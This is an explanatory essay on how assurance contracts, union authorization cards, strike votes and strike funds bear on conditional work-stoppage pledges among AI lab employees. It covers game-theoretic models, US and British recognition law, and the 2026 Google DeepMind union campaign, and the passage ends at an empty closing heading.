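# What union cards, strike votes and strike funds teach about conditional pledges by AI lab staff

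## Cards, strike votes and strike funds as conditional commitments

An assurance contract is a promise that binds a person only if a stated number of other people make it too. For example, a town might collect pledges for a bridge, with nobody paying unless the pledges cover the cost. Labor unions have long faced a harder version of this problem. A strike that too few people join costs the strikers their wages and wins them nothing, so unions try to learn how many will act before anyone has to. Employees sign cards, vote on whether to authorize a strike, and save money to support strikers.

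In 2026, people in and around the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, began to discuss a conditional pledge, meaning an assurance contract among employees to take some action together. Each signer would stop work on making AI more powerful once enough colleagues, including those at rival firms, had promised the same. Few of these employees have a union to organize the pledge for them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures that put union membership at 3.7% in American computer and mathematical occupations, against 10% in other industries.

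### Ten colleagues and a threshold of six

Suppose ten colleagues must each decide whether to take some action, such as a walkout. Each person who acts loses 2 points, through lost pay or a manager's anger. If at least six act, the walkout works and all ten gain 3 points, including anyone who stayed at their desk. If fewer than six act, nobody gains, and the people who walked out still lose 2.

If fewer than five others act, any one of the ten loses 2 by walking out and nothing by staying. Her choice changes the result only when exactly five others act, in which case she comes out 1 ahead by joining and gets nothing by staying. If six or more others act, she gets 1 by joining and 3 by staying. A pledge that binds only when six people have signed changes just one of these payoffs, reducing the loss of 2 to zero.

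| Others who act (or sign) | She acts, with no pledge | She signs a pledge that binds at six, and keeps it | She stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the pledge, a day on which nobody acts is an equilibrium, meaning that no single person does better by changing course alone. It is a poor one, because six people acting would produce gains of 30 at a cost of 12. Exactly six people acting is also an equilibrium, but there are 210 ways to choose six people out of ten, and a colleague who acts after guessing wrong about the other five loses 2. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analyzed games with this structure, in which each player either makes a fixed contribution or does not. They also found that the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium, but knowing that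 it exists does not help the ten colleagues reach it.

The top and bottom rows of the table show different problems that people often confuse. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates them with a story about a town that must raise a dike to six feet before a river floods. A townsman who leaves the digging to his neighbors because they will finish without him is free riding, since he benefits from their work. Tabarrok also imagines a town where nobody would knowingly free ride, but nobody knows this about the others. The dike still doesn't get built, because the townspeople lack assurance that others will help, and even a conscientious person won't waste effort on a dike that will never hold.

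### What the pledge leaves unsolved

A colleague who signs when only three others do owes nothing and loses nothing, so the pledge directly addresses the lack of assurance. It does not change the bottom row, where six others have signed and she still does better by not signing.

The sheet can stay blank, because a colleague who expects nobody else to sign gets 0 whether or not she signs. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, gave a hopeful answer to a closely related problem. In their model, a group wants a streetlight. Each person gives whatever he likes to a collector, who buys the light if the money covers the price and otherwise refunds everyone. They proved that the stable outcomes are exactly the efficient ones if players avoid any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and if outcomes must survive small mistakes by the other players.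 The ten-colleague case shows why mistakes matter. If each of the others has a slight chance of signing on a whim, five stray signatures are far likelier than six, and her signature is worth adding when exactly five others sign, so she signs.

Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everybody knows what the light is worth to everybody else, and they warn that people may give too little when that isn't so. Tabarrok objects that if agreeing has even a small downside (in his story, the walk to the town hall), anyone who expects the others to refuse strictly prefers to refuse as well, so pessimism confirms itself. This objection is stronger in a workplace, where an employee whose manager might see the list of names faces a much larger downside.

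Tabarrok's mayor can get rid of free riding by announcing that work will start only if everyone agrees. Any one refusal would then stop the work, so nobody can leave it to the others. But that refusal would also let the town flood. Among the ten colleagues, a threshold of ten would also be wasteful, since four people would each give up 2 for a result that the other six could have secured.

Signers can also defect after the count, meaning that they fail to act as they had signed or voted to act. Suppose seven of the ten sign, so the pledge takes effect and all seven are supposed to walk out and finish 1 ahead. Any one of them can see that the other six are enough, and that she gets 3 if she stays at work. If two of the seven think this way, only five walk out, the action fails, and each of the five loses 2 because they relied on the others' promises.

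Bagnoli and Lipman's model avoids the problem of broken pledges because the collector already holds the money when he counts it. Tabarrok assumes an enforceable contract. Employees can't hand over next month's refusal to work in advance, so a labor pledge, unlike a crowdfunding pledge, depends on people keeping their word.

A signer who cares only about her own payoff weighs the loss of 2 from walking out against a gain of 3 multiplied by the chance that her own action tips the result. She walks out only if that chance is at least two-thirds. With exactly six signers, she tips the result whenever the other five all keep their word. If each does so independently with the same probability, she has to trust that this probability is about 92% or more. With seven signers, she tips the result only if exactly one of the other six defects. The chance of that is at most about 40%, however reliable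 they are, which is below the two-thirds she needs. Adding a seventh signer as a margin of safety therefore removes a purely selfish signer's reason to keep the pledge. Real colleagues have other reasons to keep it, such as loyalty or the prospect of facing one another afterwards, but how strongly those reasons motivate them is an empirical question.

### Paying signers when the pledge fails

Tabarrok's remedy for self-confirming pessimism is the dominant assurance contract. An organizer offers each member of a group the same terms. If fewer than some number K accept, the organizer pays a bonus F to everyone who accepted. If K or more accept, each of them pays a price S, and the organizer supplies something worth V to every member of the group.

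If a sponsor promises 0.5 to each signer when fewer than six of the ten colleagues sign, the 0 in the pledge column becomes 0.5, while staying out still yields 0. A colleague who expects the pledge to fail now has a reason to sign it, so having nobody sign is no longer a stable outcome. If the contract requires everyone to accept, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do. Economists call this a dominant strategy, which gives the dominant assurance contract its name. With a lower threshold, K, Tabarrok shows that exactly K people accept and the rest free ride, enjoying the result without contributing, though the group still gets what it wanted. The bonus can be tiny, because in his model the organizer never pays it, but it must exceed the burden of signing.

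Tabarrok, who invented dominant assurance contracts, cites a laboratory experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which the contracts increased the provision of public goods (Cato Unbound, *Making Markets Work Better*, 2017). In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he reports that further tests with Cason and Zubrickas also worked. These experiments involved contributions of money and did not test whether people keep a costly promise after the count.

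On an AI safety forum, someone proposed the same device for the labs. A sponsor would offer a contract to engineers at certain major companies. If at least 90% of the engineers at each company signed by the end of 2024, all of them would quit. Otherwise, the sponsor would pay each signer $500. If 899 engineers signed at a company with 1,000, one short of the threshold, the sponsor would owe them $449,500, a small sum by the industry's standards.

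Tabarrok's result depends on each person valuing success more than what they give up for it. When they don't, he shows that K−1 people accept, the contract fails by one signature, and the organizer pays everyone who signed. Many engineers may not value success that much. In the same forum discussion, someone pointed out that staff at each lab tend to think their own employer is more responsible than the next one, and would think a mass resignation helped the worst competitor. Someone with that view might sign for the $500, but only while sure the contract would fail.

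Enforcement is the other problem, and the bonus may make it worse. If nobody can compel signers to quit, an engineer can sign, collect $500 if the count falls short, and keep her job if the count is reached. The sponsor would be buying signatures that are weak evidence of who will leave. The $500 is also small compared with what signers might risk if they are identified.

Even with perfect enforcement, the organizer has to guess how much people value the good. Tabarrok calculates a case in which valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Ignoring the good's cost, the organizer's most profitable contract needs about half the group to sign and succeeds about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues against expecting such contracts to raise large sums, because it is hard to find many people who all value a good above some floor.

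### Cards, votes and funds

An authorization card is a signed, dated statement that an employee wants a named union to represent them. Organizers collect cards within a bargaining unit, the defined group of employees whose support counts and whom the union would represent. Their goal is recognition, the employer's acceptance, voluntary or ordered, that the union bargains for that unit. If the employer agrees to recognize the union based on a count of signed cards instead of a secret ballot, this is called card check. In the United States, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a union that wins a majority in a secret ballot can force the company to bargain, though not to agree to anything. A recognized union generally represents the whole unit, so some employees can free-ride. If a union won the ballot Steinhorn describes, it would represent all 1,200 of DeepMind's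 London staff.

The ten colleagues could use signed cards to estimate which row of the table they are in. Workers give up much less by signing than by walking out, and organizers can stop if few people sign.

A strike authorization vote gives union leaders the power to call a strike but does not start one. *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce took such a vote in September 2026. The officers work for staffing agencies, not for the technology companies. After a vote like this, leaders can settle when to go and who else is going, which the ten colleagues could not settle by guessing. They can also threaten a strike in negotiations without ever calling one.

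A strike fund is money saved in advance to pay members while they are on strike. If a fund pays 1 to each person who walks out, the cost of acting in the example falls from 2 to 1, and a selfish signer needs only a one-in-three chance of tipping the result. With six signers, she now needs each of the others to be about 80% reliable instead of 92%. With seven, keeping the pledge can now be worth her while, provided the others are each between about 73% and 91% reliable. If the fund paid more than 2, she would do better by walking out whatever the others did. Strike pay goes to people who act, whereas Tabarrok's bonus goes to people who signed something that never took effect, so strike pay is better suited to cases where the worry is that people will sign and then stay at work.

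Cards, strike votes and strike funds only loosely resemble assurance contracts. A card states no condition, and it obliges nobody to strike or even to vote yes in a ballot, so a signer who changes her mind breaks no promise. Enough cards can lead to a ballot or to recognition, but these are procedural steps that require no sacrifice from the signers. A yes vote in a strike ballot lets the leaders decide whether to call a strike, and a strike fund has no threshold. Instead of using a contract, unions order the steps so that nobody has to give up a day's pay until counts from earlier, less demanding steps suggest that enough others will do the same.

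AI lab staff took up the idea in 2026 after a year in which acting alone had gone badly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his company equity was due to vest, as NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* recounts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who objected to military contracts, used sick leave and vacation to stop work on her own before she resigned. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year." A lone resignation also invites the objection, made in the discussion of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, that the replacement will be nearly as able and care less about the danger. The companies describe a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI's builders that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no single lab could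 risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees signed a statement that summer asking Washington to help, but signing it committed nobody to stop work, and Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, argues that earlier open letters had failed to keep Google out of a classified Pentagon deal. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge across the labs, starts from the guess that many researchers carry on partly because they feel powerless alone. Lovely and Astral Codex Ten both expect researchers to lose their bargaining power once AI systems can do AI research themselves, which Astral Codex Ten thinks could begin as soon as 2027.

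## What a union card says and how many are enough

A typical American authorization card is about the size of an index card and has spaces for the date and the employee's name, employer, job and contact details. An employee who signs it authorizes the union to represent her in collective bargaining, which means negotiating with the employer over pay and working conditions.

The National Labor Relations Board (the Board), the federal agency that runs union elections and rules on violations of labor law, wants cards to be dated and generally disregards any that are more than a year old. An organizer who needs 18 months to collect cards in a large office therefore starts losing her earliest signatures before she finishes. Signers can also withdraw, but a card normally still counts unless the signer tells the union she has changed her mind before it claims a majority.

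Some cards commit the signer to less. On an election-only card, she asks the Board to hold a vote without saying whether she wants the union. Organizers can use that card to get an election, but not to prove that she has chosen the union. On a dual-purpose card, she both asks for a vote and chooses the union. These differences matter when a union loses an election and asks the Board to make the employer bargain anyway.

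### What the organizer told the signer

The Supreme Court addressed this situation in NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co. (1969), which combined disputes from several workplaces where unions had collected cards from a majority and the employers had refused to bargain. The employers argued that cards are a poor guide to what people want, since colleagues press one another to sign and organizers describe the card loosely. The Court agreed that a secret ballot is usually better evidence. But it held that if an employer's illegal conduct has made a fair election unlikely, the Board may rely on cards to issue a bargaining order, which compels the employer to negotiate.

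Some signers said organizers had told them something different from the printed text. The Court approved a rule for these cases that the Board had used since its 1963 Cumberland Shoe decision. A card counts if its text plainly authorizes the union to represent the signer, unless the organizer told her the card would be used only to obtain an election.

Whether a card counts depends mostly on whether the organizer said it would be used only to get an election. Cards still count if he says the union will probably use them to get an election first, since a signer can want representation and expect a vote before getting it. But they don't count if he tells people to ignore the wording because the card just gets everybody a vote. The Court declined to ask what each signer privately had in mind, because an employee questioned by her employer's lawyer months later, perhaps after threats, has good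 reason to claim that she never wanted a union. The Court also warned the Board's judges against applying the rule mechanically, and it left the question of dual-purpose cards undecided because none were before it.

This rule is a sensible way to decide what an employer must do, but a poor way to predict what signers will do. An organizer can talk almost entirely about the election in 200 conversations, avoid the word "only", and collect 200 cards. The Board will treat all 200 signers as having chosen the union, even though some may have wanted only a vote.

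### Thirty percent, a majority, and a margin

Organizers need support from 30% of a bargaining unit to get an election. *Cards On The Table* (2026), by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that advises employers, describes this as an administrative "showing of interest", for which the National Labor Relations Board has accepted electronic signatures since 2015. The Board is only deciding whether a vote is worth holding, so cards that ask only for an election are enough.

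A majority of cards is enough for card check, and the union must prove it had that majority to get a bargaining order if the employer breaks the law badly enough to spoil an election.

Organizers rarely file at 30%, because they then have to win the election and they expect some signers to fall away before it. A common rule of thumb is to wait for 60% or 70%, and some unions want more. In the election itself the Board counts only the people who vote, so the number of supporters a union needs can fall as well as rise along the way. For a unit of 1,200 people, the steps look like this:

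| Step | Counted against | Supporters needed in a unit of 1,200 | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing of interest, 30% | Whole unit | 360 | The Board can hold an election |
| Card majority | Whole unit | 601 | Recognition if the employer agrees, or a possible bargaining order if it breaks the law |
| Organizers' usual target, 60–70% | Whole unit | 720–840 | The union files with a margin for lost support |
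| Election majority | Votes cast | 301 if 600 people vote | Recognition for the whole unit |

A dispute at Innercare, a nonprofit healthcare provider in Southern California, shows how much the results of these tests can differ. In 2024 a union there submitted 258 cards for a unit of about 463 people, or 55.7%. It then lost the election by 214 votes to 132. In October 2026 an administrative law judge, who hears a case before it reaches the Board's members, found that Innercare had committed many violations during the campaign, including firing five employees for union activity, and concluded that they justified setting the election aside.

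She still refused to order Innercare to bargain. The union had collected 82 of its cards through an online form, and she credited only one of those, because nobody had reliably tied the other 81 to the employees named on them. That left 177 cards, or 38% of the unit, which was more than the 139 needed for an election but 55 short of the 232 needed to prove a majority. The union has asked the Board to reverse her, arguing that she set the standard of proof too high. A campaign therefore has to know early whether it is collecting cards to get an election or to prove a majority.

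### Whether a card majority can force recognition

In Linden Lumber (1974), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an employer that had broken no law could refuse to recognize a union, even if the union had valid cards from a majority of workers. The employer did not have to request an election, so a union that wanted one had to request it itself. This remained the rule for nearly fifty years.

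The Board moved part of that burden to employers in Cemex Construction Materials Pacific (2023). An employer that receives a demand for recognition backed by a majority of workers now has two weeks to recognize the union or petition for an election. A company that does neither risks a finding that it has illegally refused to bargain. According to Mondaq's *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure*, an administrative law judge recently upheld a bargaining order on this basis against Amazon, which had declined to file for an election at its San Francisco warehouse even though a majority of workers there had signed cards.

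An employer that misses the two-week deadline can still petition for an election. St. John's College petitioned three months after a union demanded recognition in December 2023, and a regional official dismissed the petition as too late. Mondaq's *NLRB Bargaining Orders* recounts that the Board reversed the dismissal because the deadline governs only whether the petition protects the employer against a charge of refusing to bargain.

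Cemex also made the consequences of employer misconduct more serious. Before it, the Board usually responded to a spoiled election by ordering another one, and kept bargaining orders for cases where a fair rerun was close to impossible. Under Cemex the usual response is a bargaining order, whatever the vote was. A single violation is enough only if it is serious enough to justify setting the election aside. Law firms have sometimes described the rule to employers in more alarming terms, as in Mondaq's article, which warns that "even a single unfair labor practice" (the legal name for a violation of this kind) puts the election at risk.

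One of the first tests in court came from a Kentucky distillery owned by Brown-Forman. After the company learned that a union held cards from a majority, it announced a $4-an-hour raise, then put it into effect and gave employees a bottle of bourbon. The union lost the election 45 to 14. The Board ordered the company to bargain, relying on Cemex alone. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, accepted that the company had committed several violations but refused to enforce the order. As National Law Review's *NLRB’s Aggressive Bargaining Order Framework Rejected by Sixth Circuit as Agency Overreach* explains, the majority thought the Board had used a single dispute to write a general rule for future cases, instead of going through its formal rulemaking procedure. The court did not address the duty to recognize the union or petition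 for an election within two weeks, and in June it declined to reconsider the case.

Other courts have avoided the question. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the order against Cemex itself, but it relied on the older Gissel grounds. National Law Review's *Cemex Status Quo* notes that a dissenting judge called the Sixth Circuit's reasoning "persuasive". The appeals court in Washington also relied on Gissel in June, in a case about the Red Rock casino company. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear Cemex's appeal. The order it left in place rested on Gissel, so National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* (2026) is right to treat the newer framework as undecided.

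Cemex was therefore still Board law at the end of November 2026, but the Board may soon abandon it. Republicans gained a 3–1 majority in August, and by custom the Board overturns precedent only with three votes. Its General Counsel, Crystal Carey, the agency's prosecutor, has since filed a brief asking the Board to restore the earlier rule, which let an employer refuse recognition and leave the union to seek an election. Jackson Lewis' *Top Five Labor Law Developments For September 2026* (2026) reports her argument that Cemex conflicts with both Gissel and Linden Lumber.

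General Counsel Carey may run short of time. Jackson Lewis' *Potential NLRB and Labor Law Shifts After 2026 Midterms* (2026) counts 13 areas of precedent that she wants the Board to reconsider, only one of which the Board had dealt with by mid-November. The chairman's term expires in December 2027, and the firm thinks the new Democratic Senate will almost certainly not confirm a replacement. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) advises employers to keep following existing decisions until the Board issues new ones.

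Staff at an American AI lab would be unwise to rely on Cemex. An employer can generally appeal a Board order in any circuit where it does business, so a company with customers in Ohio could probably choose the Sixth Circuit. Even if Cemex survives, a company that petitions promptly and obeys the law still gets an election. In practice, a card majority gives employees a vote, which they could have had with cards from 30% of staff, and some protection if the company breaks the law.

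### Choosing the unit changes the percentage

All of these shares depend on who belongs in the unit. Suppose an AI lab has 1,000 staff, 400 of them in research and engineering. Organizers have 240 signatures, 210 of them from research and engineering. The 240 signatures cover 24% of the whole company, too few even for an election, but the 210 cover 52.5% of a unit limited to research and engineering.

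The union proposes the unit, and the Board asks whether the people in it have enough in common in their work, pay and management to bargain together. Employers often argue for a larger unit, sometimes because the people they want to add include few union supporters. Since 2022 the Board has required such employers to show that the interests of the people left out overlap overwhelmingly with those of the people in the unit. Jackson Lewis lists this test among the rules the present Board might revisit.

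Federal law also excludes supervisors from the unit. A supervisor, whatever their job title, is someone with the authority to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions, using independent judgment. People at an AI lab could disagree at length about whether a research lead who divides up work among four colleagues counts as a supervisor.

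Suppose that 60 of the 400 researchers and engineers turn out to be supervisors. If 20 of them had signed, the count becomes 190 out of 340, and support rises to 56%. If 50 had signed, the count becomes 160 out of 340, or 47%, which is no longer a majority. Excluding supervisors therefore helps a campaign if few of them signed and hurts it if most did. The Board may also discount cards that a supervisor collected from people who report to her.

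Employers are also bringing a new legal challenge to the long-standing rule that a union needs only a majority of those who vote to win an election, according to Law360's *New NLRB Challenge May Make Elections Tougher For Unions*. If the Board had to require a majority of the whole bargaining unit, a union at a workplace of 1,200 would need 601 votes. With a turnout of 600, it would lose even if everyone voted yes.

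### The campaign at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, employees at Google DeepMind's London office began trying to make the lab the first leading AI lab with a recognized union. Many of them objected to Google's military work and to its decision in February 2025 to drop a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, wrote to management asking for recognition and gave the company ten working days to reply.

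Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that 98% had backed the move in a vote of CWU members at DeepMind. The headline is easy to misread, because employees who had not joined the CWU did not vote. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* quotes the reply from Google's spokesperson that "there has been no vote to unionise". Both statements can be true, because the company was talking about the whole workforce.

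The CWU has not published how many members it had at DeepMind, and without that number the 98% vote is very weak evidence of support in the office. If 100 members voted, 98 were in favor, or about 8% of a unit of 1,200. At least 614 people would have had to vote for 98% to amount to a majority of that unit. The union therefore needs other evidence to show broad support. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) refers to "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees joining but gives no figure.

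The size of the unit is uncertain too. In May the CWU referred to over 1,000 workers at the London offices. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, gives roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles", while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. These may be rounded versions of one number or counts of different groups. If the unit includes product teams but excludes some researchers, a win would give the union less influence over the people whose absence would most slow the development of new models.

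Management refused voluntary recognition in a letter of 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-funded service that mediates between employers and unions. Under British rules, this opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the parties could extend, as Muvija M (2026) reported for Reuters. DeepMind told staff by email that the talks might lead within months to a formal vote open to everyone eligible, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian account of the Guardian's reporting.

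The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had treated them as a box-ticking exercise. DeepMind responded that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who did not. On 12 November, almost six months after the refusal, the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognize a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result would bind the company.

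The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier application by Unite and the CWU concerning Google UK Limited. That application evidently did not bring lasting recognition, since Google's spokesperson confirmed in May 2026 that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognized union. The choice between these two employers greatly affects the unions' share of support, because Google has about 7,000 other employees in Britain. At DeepMind, 600 supporters would be half of a unit of 1,200 but only about 7% of the combined workforce.

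### What the unions need in Britain

For many years the Committee would accept a British union's application only if at least 10% of the unit were union members and a majority of the unit were likely to favor recognition. To win the ballot, the union needed more yes votes than no votes, and yes votes from at least 40% of the whole unit. A union with a majority of the unit as members could win recognition without a ballot, although the Committee could insist on one.

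The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for dropping both the likely-majority test and the 40% requirement. It also lets ministers lower the membership test from 10% to as little as 2%. The government scheduled the recognition changes for April 2026, seven months before the DeepMind application. Steinhorn writes that the union will win the coming ballot if more employees vote yes than no, which fits the new rule.

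Her two sources among the organizers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will vote, and that most of those who do will vote yes. That could mean as few as 301 yes votes out of 601, or about 25% of the unit. This total would be enough to win under the new rule but not under the old one, which required 480.

Another British ballot, at the video game company Rockstar Games, closed on 26 November 2026. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports a turnout of 93.2%, with 24.7% of voters in favor, so about 23% of all eligible staff voted yes. That is nearly the share of the workforce that could win at DeepMind if half of the staff voted, but at Rockstar the union lost by three to one. The difference in outcome would come almost entirely from how many opponents voted.

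By 1 December nobody had announced a date for the DeepMind ballot, though staff leading the campaign expected the vote in the coming months. If the two sides disagree about the unit, the Committee will have to settle that first, and its decision could change the number of eligible voters.

Since 30 October, a separate change in the law has given British unions a right of access to workplaces, and with it more chance to make their case to people who have not joined. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* describes how Google agreed to let the union Prospect meet its employees in the office and contact them online. The agreement covers the 7,000 other Google staff but not DeepMind's. UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*, relaying the Guardian, reports that DeepMind should get its own arrangement. The ballot could still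 bring DeepMind's staff less than they are asking for if management wins its argument that bargaining covers holiday pay and hours but not which contracts people work on.

### Wording, expiry and the list for a conditional pledge

People drafting a conditional pledge for AI lab staff can borrow a good deal from the union card, but they should be stricter than Gissel about what signers understood. The Board can order a company to bargain even if some signers never thought hard about the card's text, but nobody can order an engineer to stop work because she signed a pledge. If an organizer told her the pledge was mainly a way to get leadership's attention, she will probably remember that when she is supposed to stop work, regardless of the pledge's wording.

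The pledge should describe one action that a signer can picture doing, including which work she will stop, how soon after the count is reached, and for how long. "I support a slowdown" belongs on a separate petition, just as a union card that only requests an election differs from one that authorizes the union to represent the signer. Before counting a signature, an organizer could ask the signer to write a sentence in her own words about what she has agreed to do. Some people would back out, but their signatures would not have been worth much.

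An expiry date matters because the total can include people who have left or changed their minds. Suppose a campaign gains 50 signatures a month for a year, and each month 3% of the existing signers leave the company or quietly change their minds. The organizers end the year with 600 signatures but only about 510 supporters. If the threshold is 550, they will appear to have passed it while being about 40 people short. Letting signatures lapse after six months would limit the error, but this campaign would then never have more than 300 live signatures at once unless people renewed. Slow campaigns therefore need renewals, though fast ones may not. Either way, signers should be able to withdraw easily before the count, so that people who have changed their minds aren't counted and then fail to show up.

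The hardest choice in setting a pledge threshold is the denominator. A union can win an election and gain recognition with the votes of a quarter of the workforce if most people don't vote. A work stoppage is different because everyone who ignored the pledge is still working. The threshold should therefore be a share of all the people who do the work in question, including those who never replied. This group need not match the legal bargaining unit. A research lead whom American law would exclude as a supervisor can sign, and her absence might matter more than most, although she has less legal protection if the company retaliates.

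Organizers also have to decide when to draw up the list. If 600 people at a lab of 1,000 have signed and the lab then hires 250 more, support drops from 60% to 48% without anyone withdrawing. Counting only people employed on a fixed date keeps later hiring from lowering that percentage. But the 250 new hires can still keep the work going, so organizers who freeze the list would have to set a higher threshold at the start or persuade the new hires to sign.

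## Who may see the names, and who checks them

Anyone who checks signatures against a list of employees learns who signed. In a union campaign this knowledge spreads in stages, and American and British procedures are designed to keep it from the employer.

The organizer who hands over the card, often a co-worker, sees the name first and may ask for the signature in a break room where other people are watching. Union staff then record the card to see which departments are behind. The employees leading the campaign usually learn most of the names too, because they have to know whom to ask next. In a workplace of 300, a few dozen people may know who signed before the union files any paperwork, and the signer depends on their discretion.

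When the union asks for an election, it sends the cards to a regional office of the Board. An agent there compares them with a list of unit employees that the employer supplies, and discards cards that have no date, are too old, or carry a name that isn't on the list. Agents don't usually compare handwriting unless someone produces evidence of forgery. Since 2015, the Board's general counsel has asked unions that submit electronic cards to supply each signer's contact details and explain how their software ensures that the named employee signed.

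In a card check, someone both sides chose, such as an arbitrator or a retired judge, does the agent's job. The union provides the cards, and the employer provides payroll records, often including signatures on tax forms. The checker compares them and announces whether the union has a majority. Employers' lawyers commonly tell managers not to look if an organizer offers to show them the cards, partly because a manager who has counted a majority can't easily claim to doubt it.

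If a union loses an election and asks for a bargaining order, it has to prove its majority at a hearing, where the employer's lawyers can examine the cards and question the people who signed them. At Innercare, the judge rejected 81 online cards at this stage. Signers therefore lose their secrecy when they have most reason to want it, while the union is accusing the employer of breaking the law.

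### Why the employer can't request the cards

The leading decision on secrecy, the Third Circuit's *Committee on Masonic Homes v. National Labor Relations Board* (1977), began at a nursing home in Elizabethtown, Pennsylvania. In February 1976 a union petitioned for an election there and submitted cards for a unit it put at about 320 people. The home replied that its payroll showed at least 480, which would raise the number of cards needed to reach 30% from 96 to 144.

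An employer can argue at a hearing about who belongs in the unit, but not about whether enough people signed, because the Board alone decides that. The home's lawyer instead requested every card under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. He said he wanted to challenge the signatures, the dates and how the union had collected the cards. A district judge ordered the Board to hand them over, saying he saw no reason why an employee should suffer embarrassment or harm if her employer learned that she had signed.

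The Third Circuit disagreed. The Act exempts personnel, medical and similar files if releasing them would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy. The judges weighed the harm to signers against the public's interest in seeing how government works, and the cards contained nothing about that. Blacking out the private parts wouldn't have solved the problem, because the home wanted the signatures. The judges also thought employees would hesitate to sign a card that their employer could read. They compared it to asking people to sign a notice displayed at work, and pointed out that employees would have to declare their support publicly to win the right to vote in secret.

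Other judges sided with the employers. In *Howard Johnson Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, a district court agreed that cards resemble personnel files but didn't think releasing them would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy. The district court in *Pacific Molasses Company v. National Labor Relations Board* also ordered the Board to produce the cards. Appeals courts overturned both orders, so the Third Circuit's view prevailed.

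Before an election, by contrast, the employer must give the union the names and addresses of everyone eligible to vote. These lists are also exempt from release to outsiders, according to the Justice Department's summary of a 1991 case, Reed v. NLRB.

### Polls in America and membership checks in Britain

An employer who can't see the cards might ask employees whether they signed. A manager who does this risks a charge of illegal interrogation, but the Board lets employers poll their staff under conditions it set in Struksnes Construction (1967). The purpose must be to test a union's claim to a majority, and the employer must tell employees so and promise not to punish anyone. The employer must use a secret ballot, and must not have broken labor law in other ways or created a coercive atmosphere. Once someone has petitioned for an election, the Board ordinarily sees no legitimate reason for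 a poll.

In Britain, the Central Arbitration Committee usually checks a union's support by comparing two confidential lists. The employer sends a list of workers in the proposed unit to a case manager on the Committee's staff, and the union sends a list of its members. The case manager looks for matches, often using dates of birth to tell apart people with the same name. She then gives both sides a result such as "130 members in a unit of 400, or 32.5%", without showing either the other's list. If the union has collected a petition, she can check it the same way.

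A check of this kind at DeepMind could produce the first figure for union support that neither side controls.

### Colleagues who watch and employers who have time

Americans have argued for decades about whether signed cards should be enough for a union to win recognition. The Employee Free Choice Act would have required the Board to certify a union without an election once a majority of workers had signed cards. The House passed it in 2007, but its supporters in the Senate could not end debate.

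Opponents of card check object that an employee who declines to sign does so in front of a colleague, who can return with others to press her again. In a secret ballot, she can vote against the wishes of those who pressed her without their knowing. Unions have also offered inducements to sign. In NLRB v. Savair (1973), the Supreme Court set aside an election in which the union had promised to waive its initiation fee for employees who signed before the vote. The Court thought this let the union buy signatures and create a false impression of its support. Tabarrok's bonus for signers raises the same doubt about whether signatures show real support.

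Unions reply that a ballot keeps each vote secret but also gives the employer weeks to influence it. Managers can hold meetings on paid time and talk privately with people whose shifts and raises they decide, while the organizer has to reach them at lunch. Some employers also fire the campaign's leaders. In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026), Cashman, a researcher at MIT's business school, cites studies that describe such firings as a signal meant to frighten other supporters, though he notes that researchers dispute how often they happen.

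The union's complaint seems more serious, because losing a job is worse than unpleasantness from colleagues. But it mainly concerns the weeks before the vote, so holding the ballot within a few days would address much of it while still protecting people from their colleagues. Economists have measured how much support unions lose in Canada when a law replaces cards with ballots.

Peer pressure makes a signature worse evidence of what someone privately wants. With a pledge to stop work, though, it could also make the signer more likely to follow through, because the colleagues who pressed her to sign will notice whether she turns up for work afterwards. A secret ballot, including one on whether to strike, shows how many people voted yes but not who they were.

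### When organizers go public

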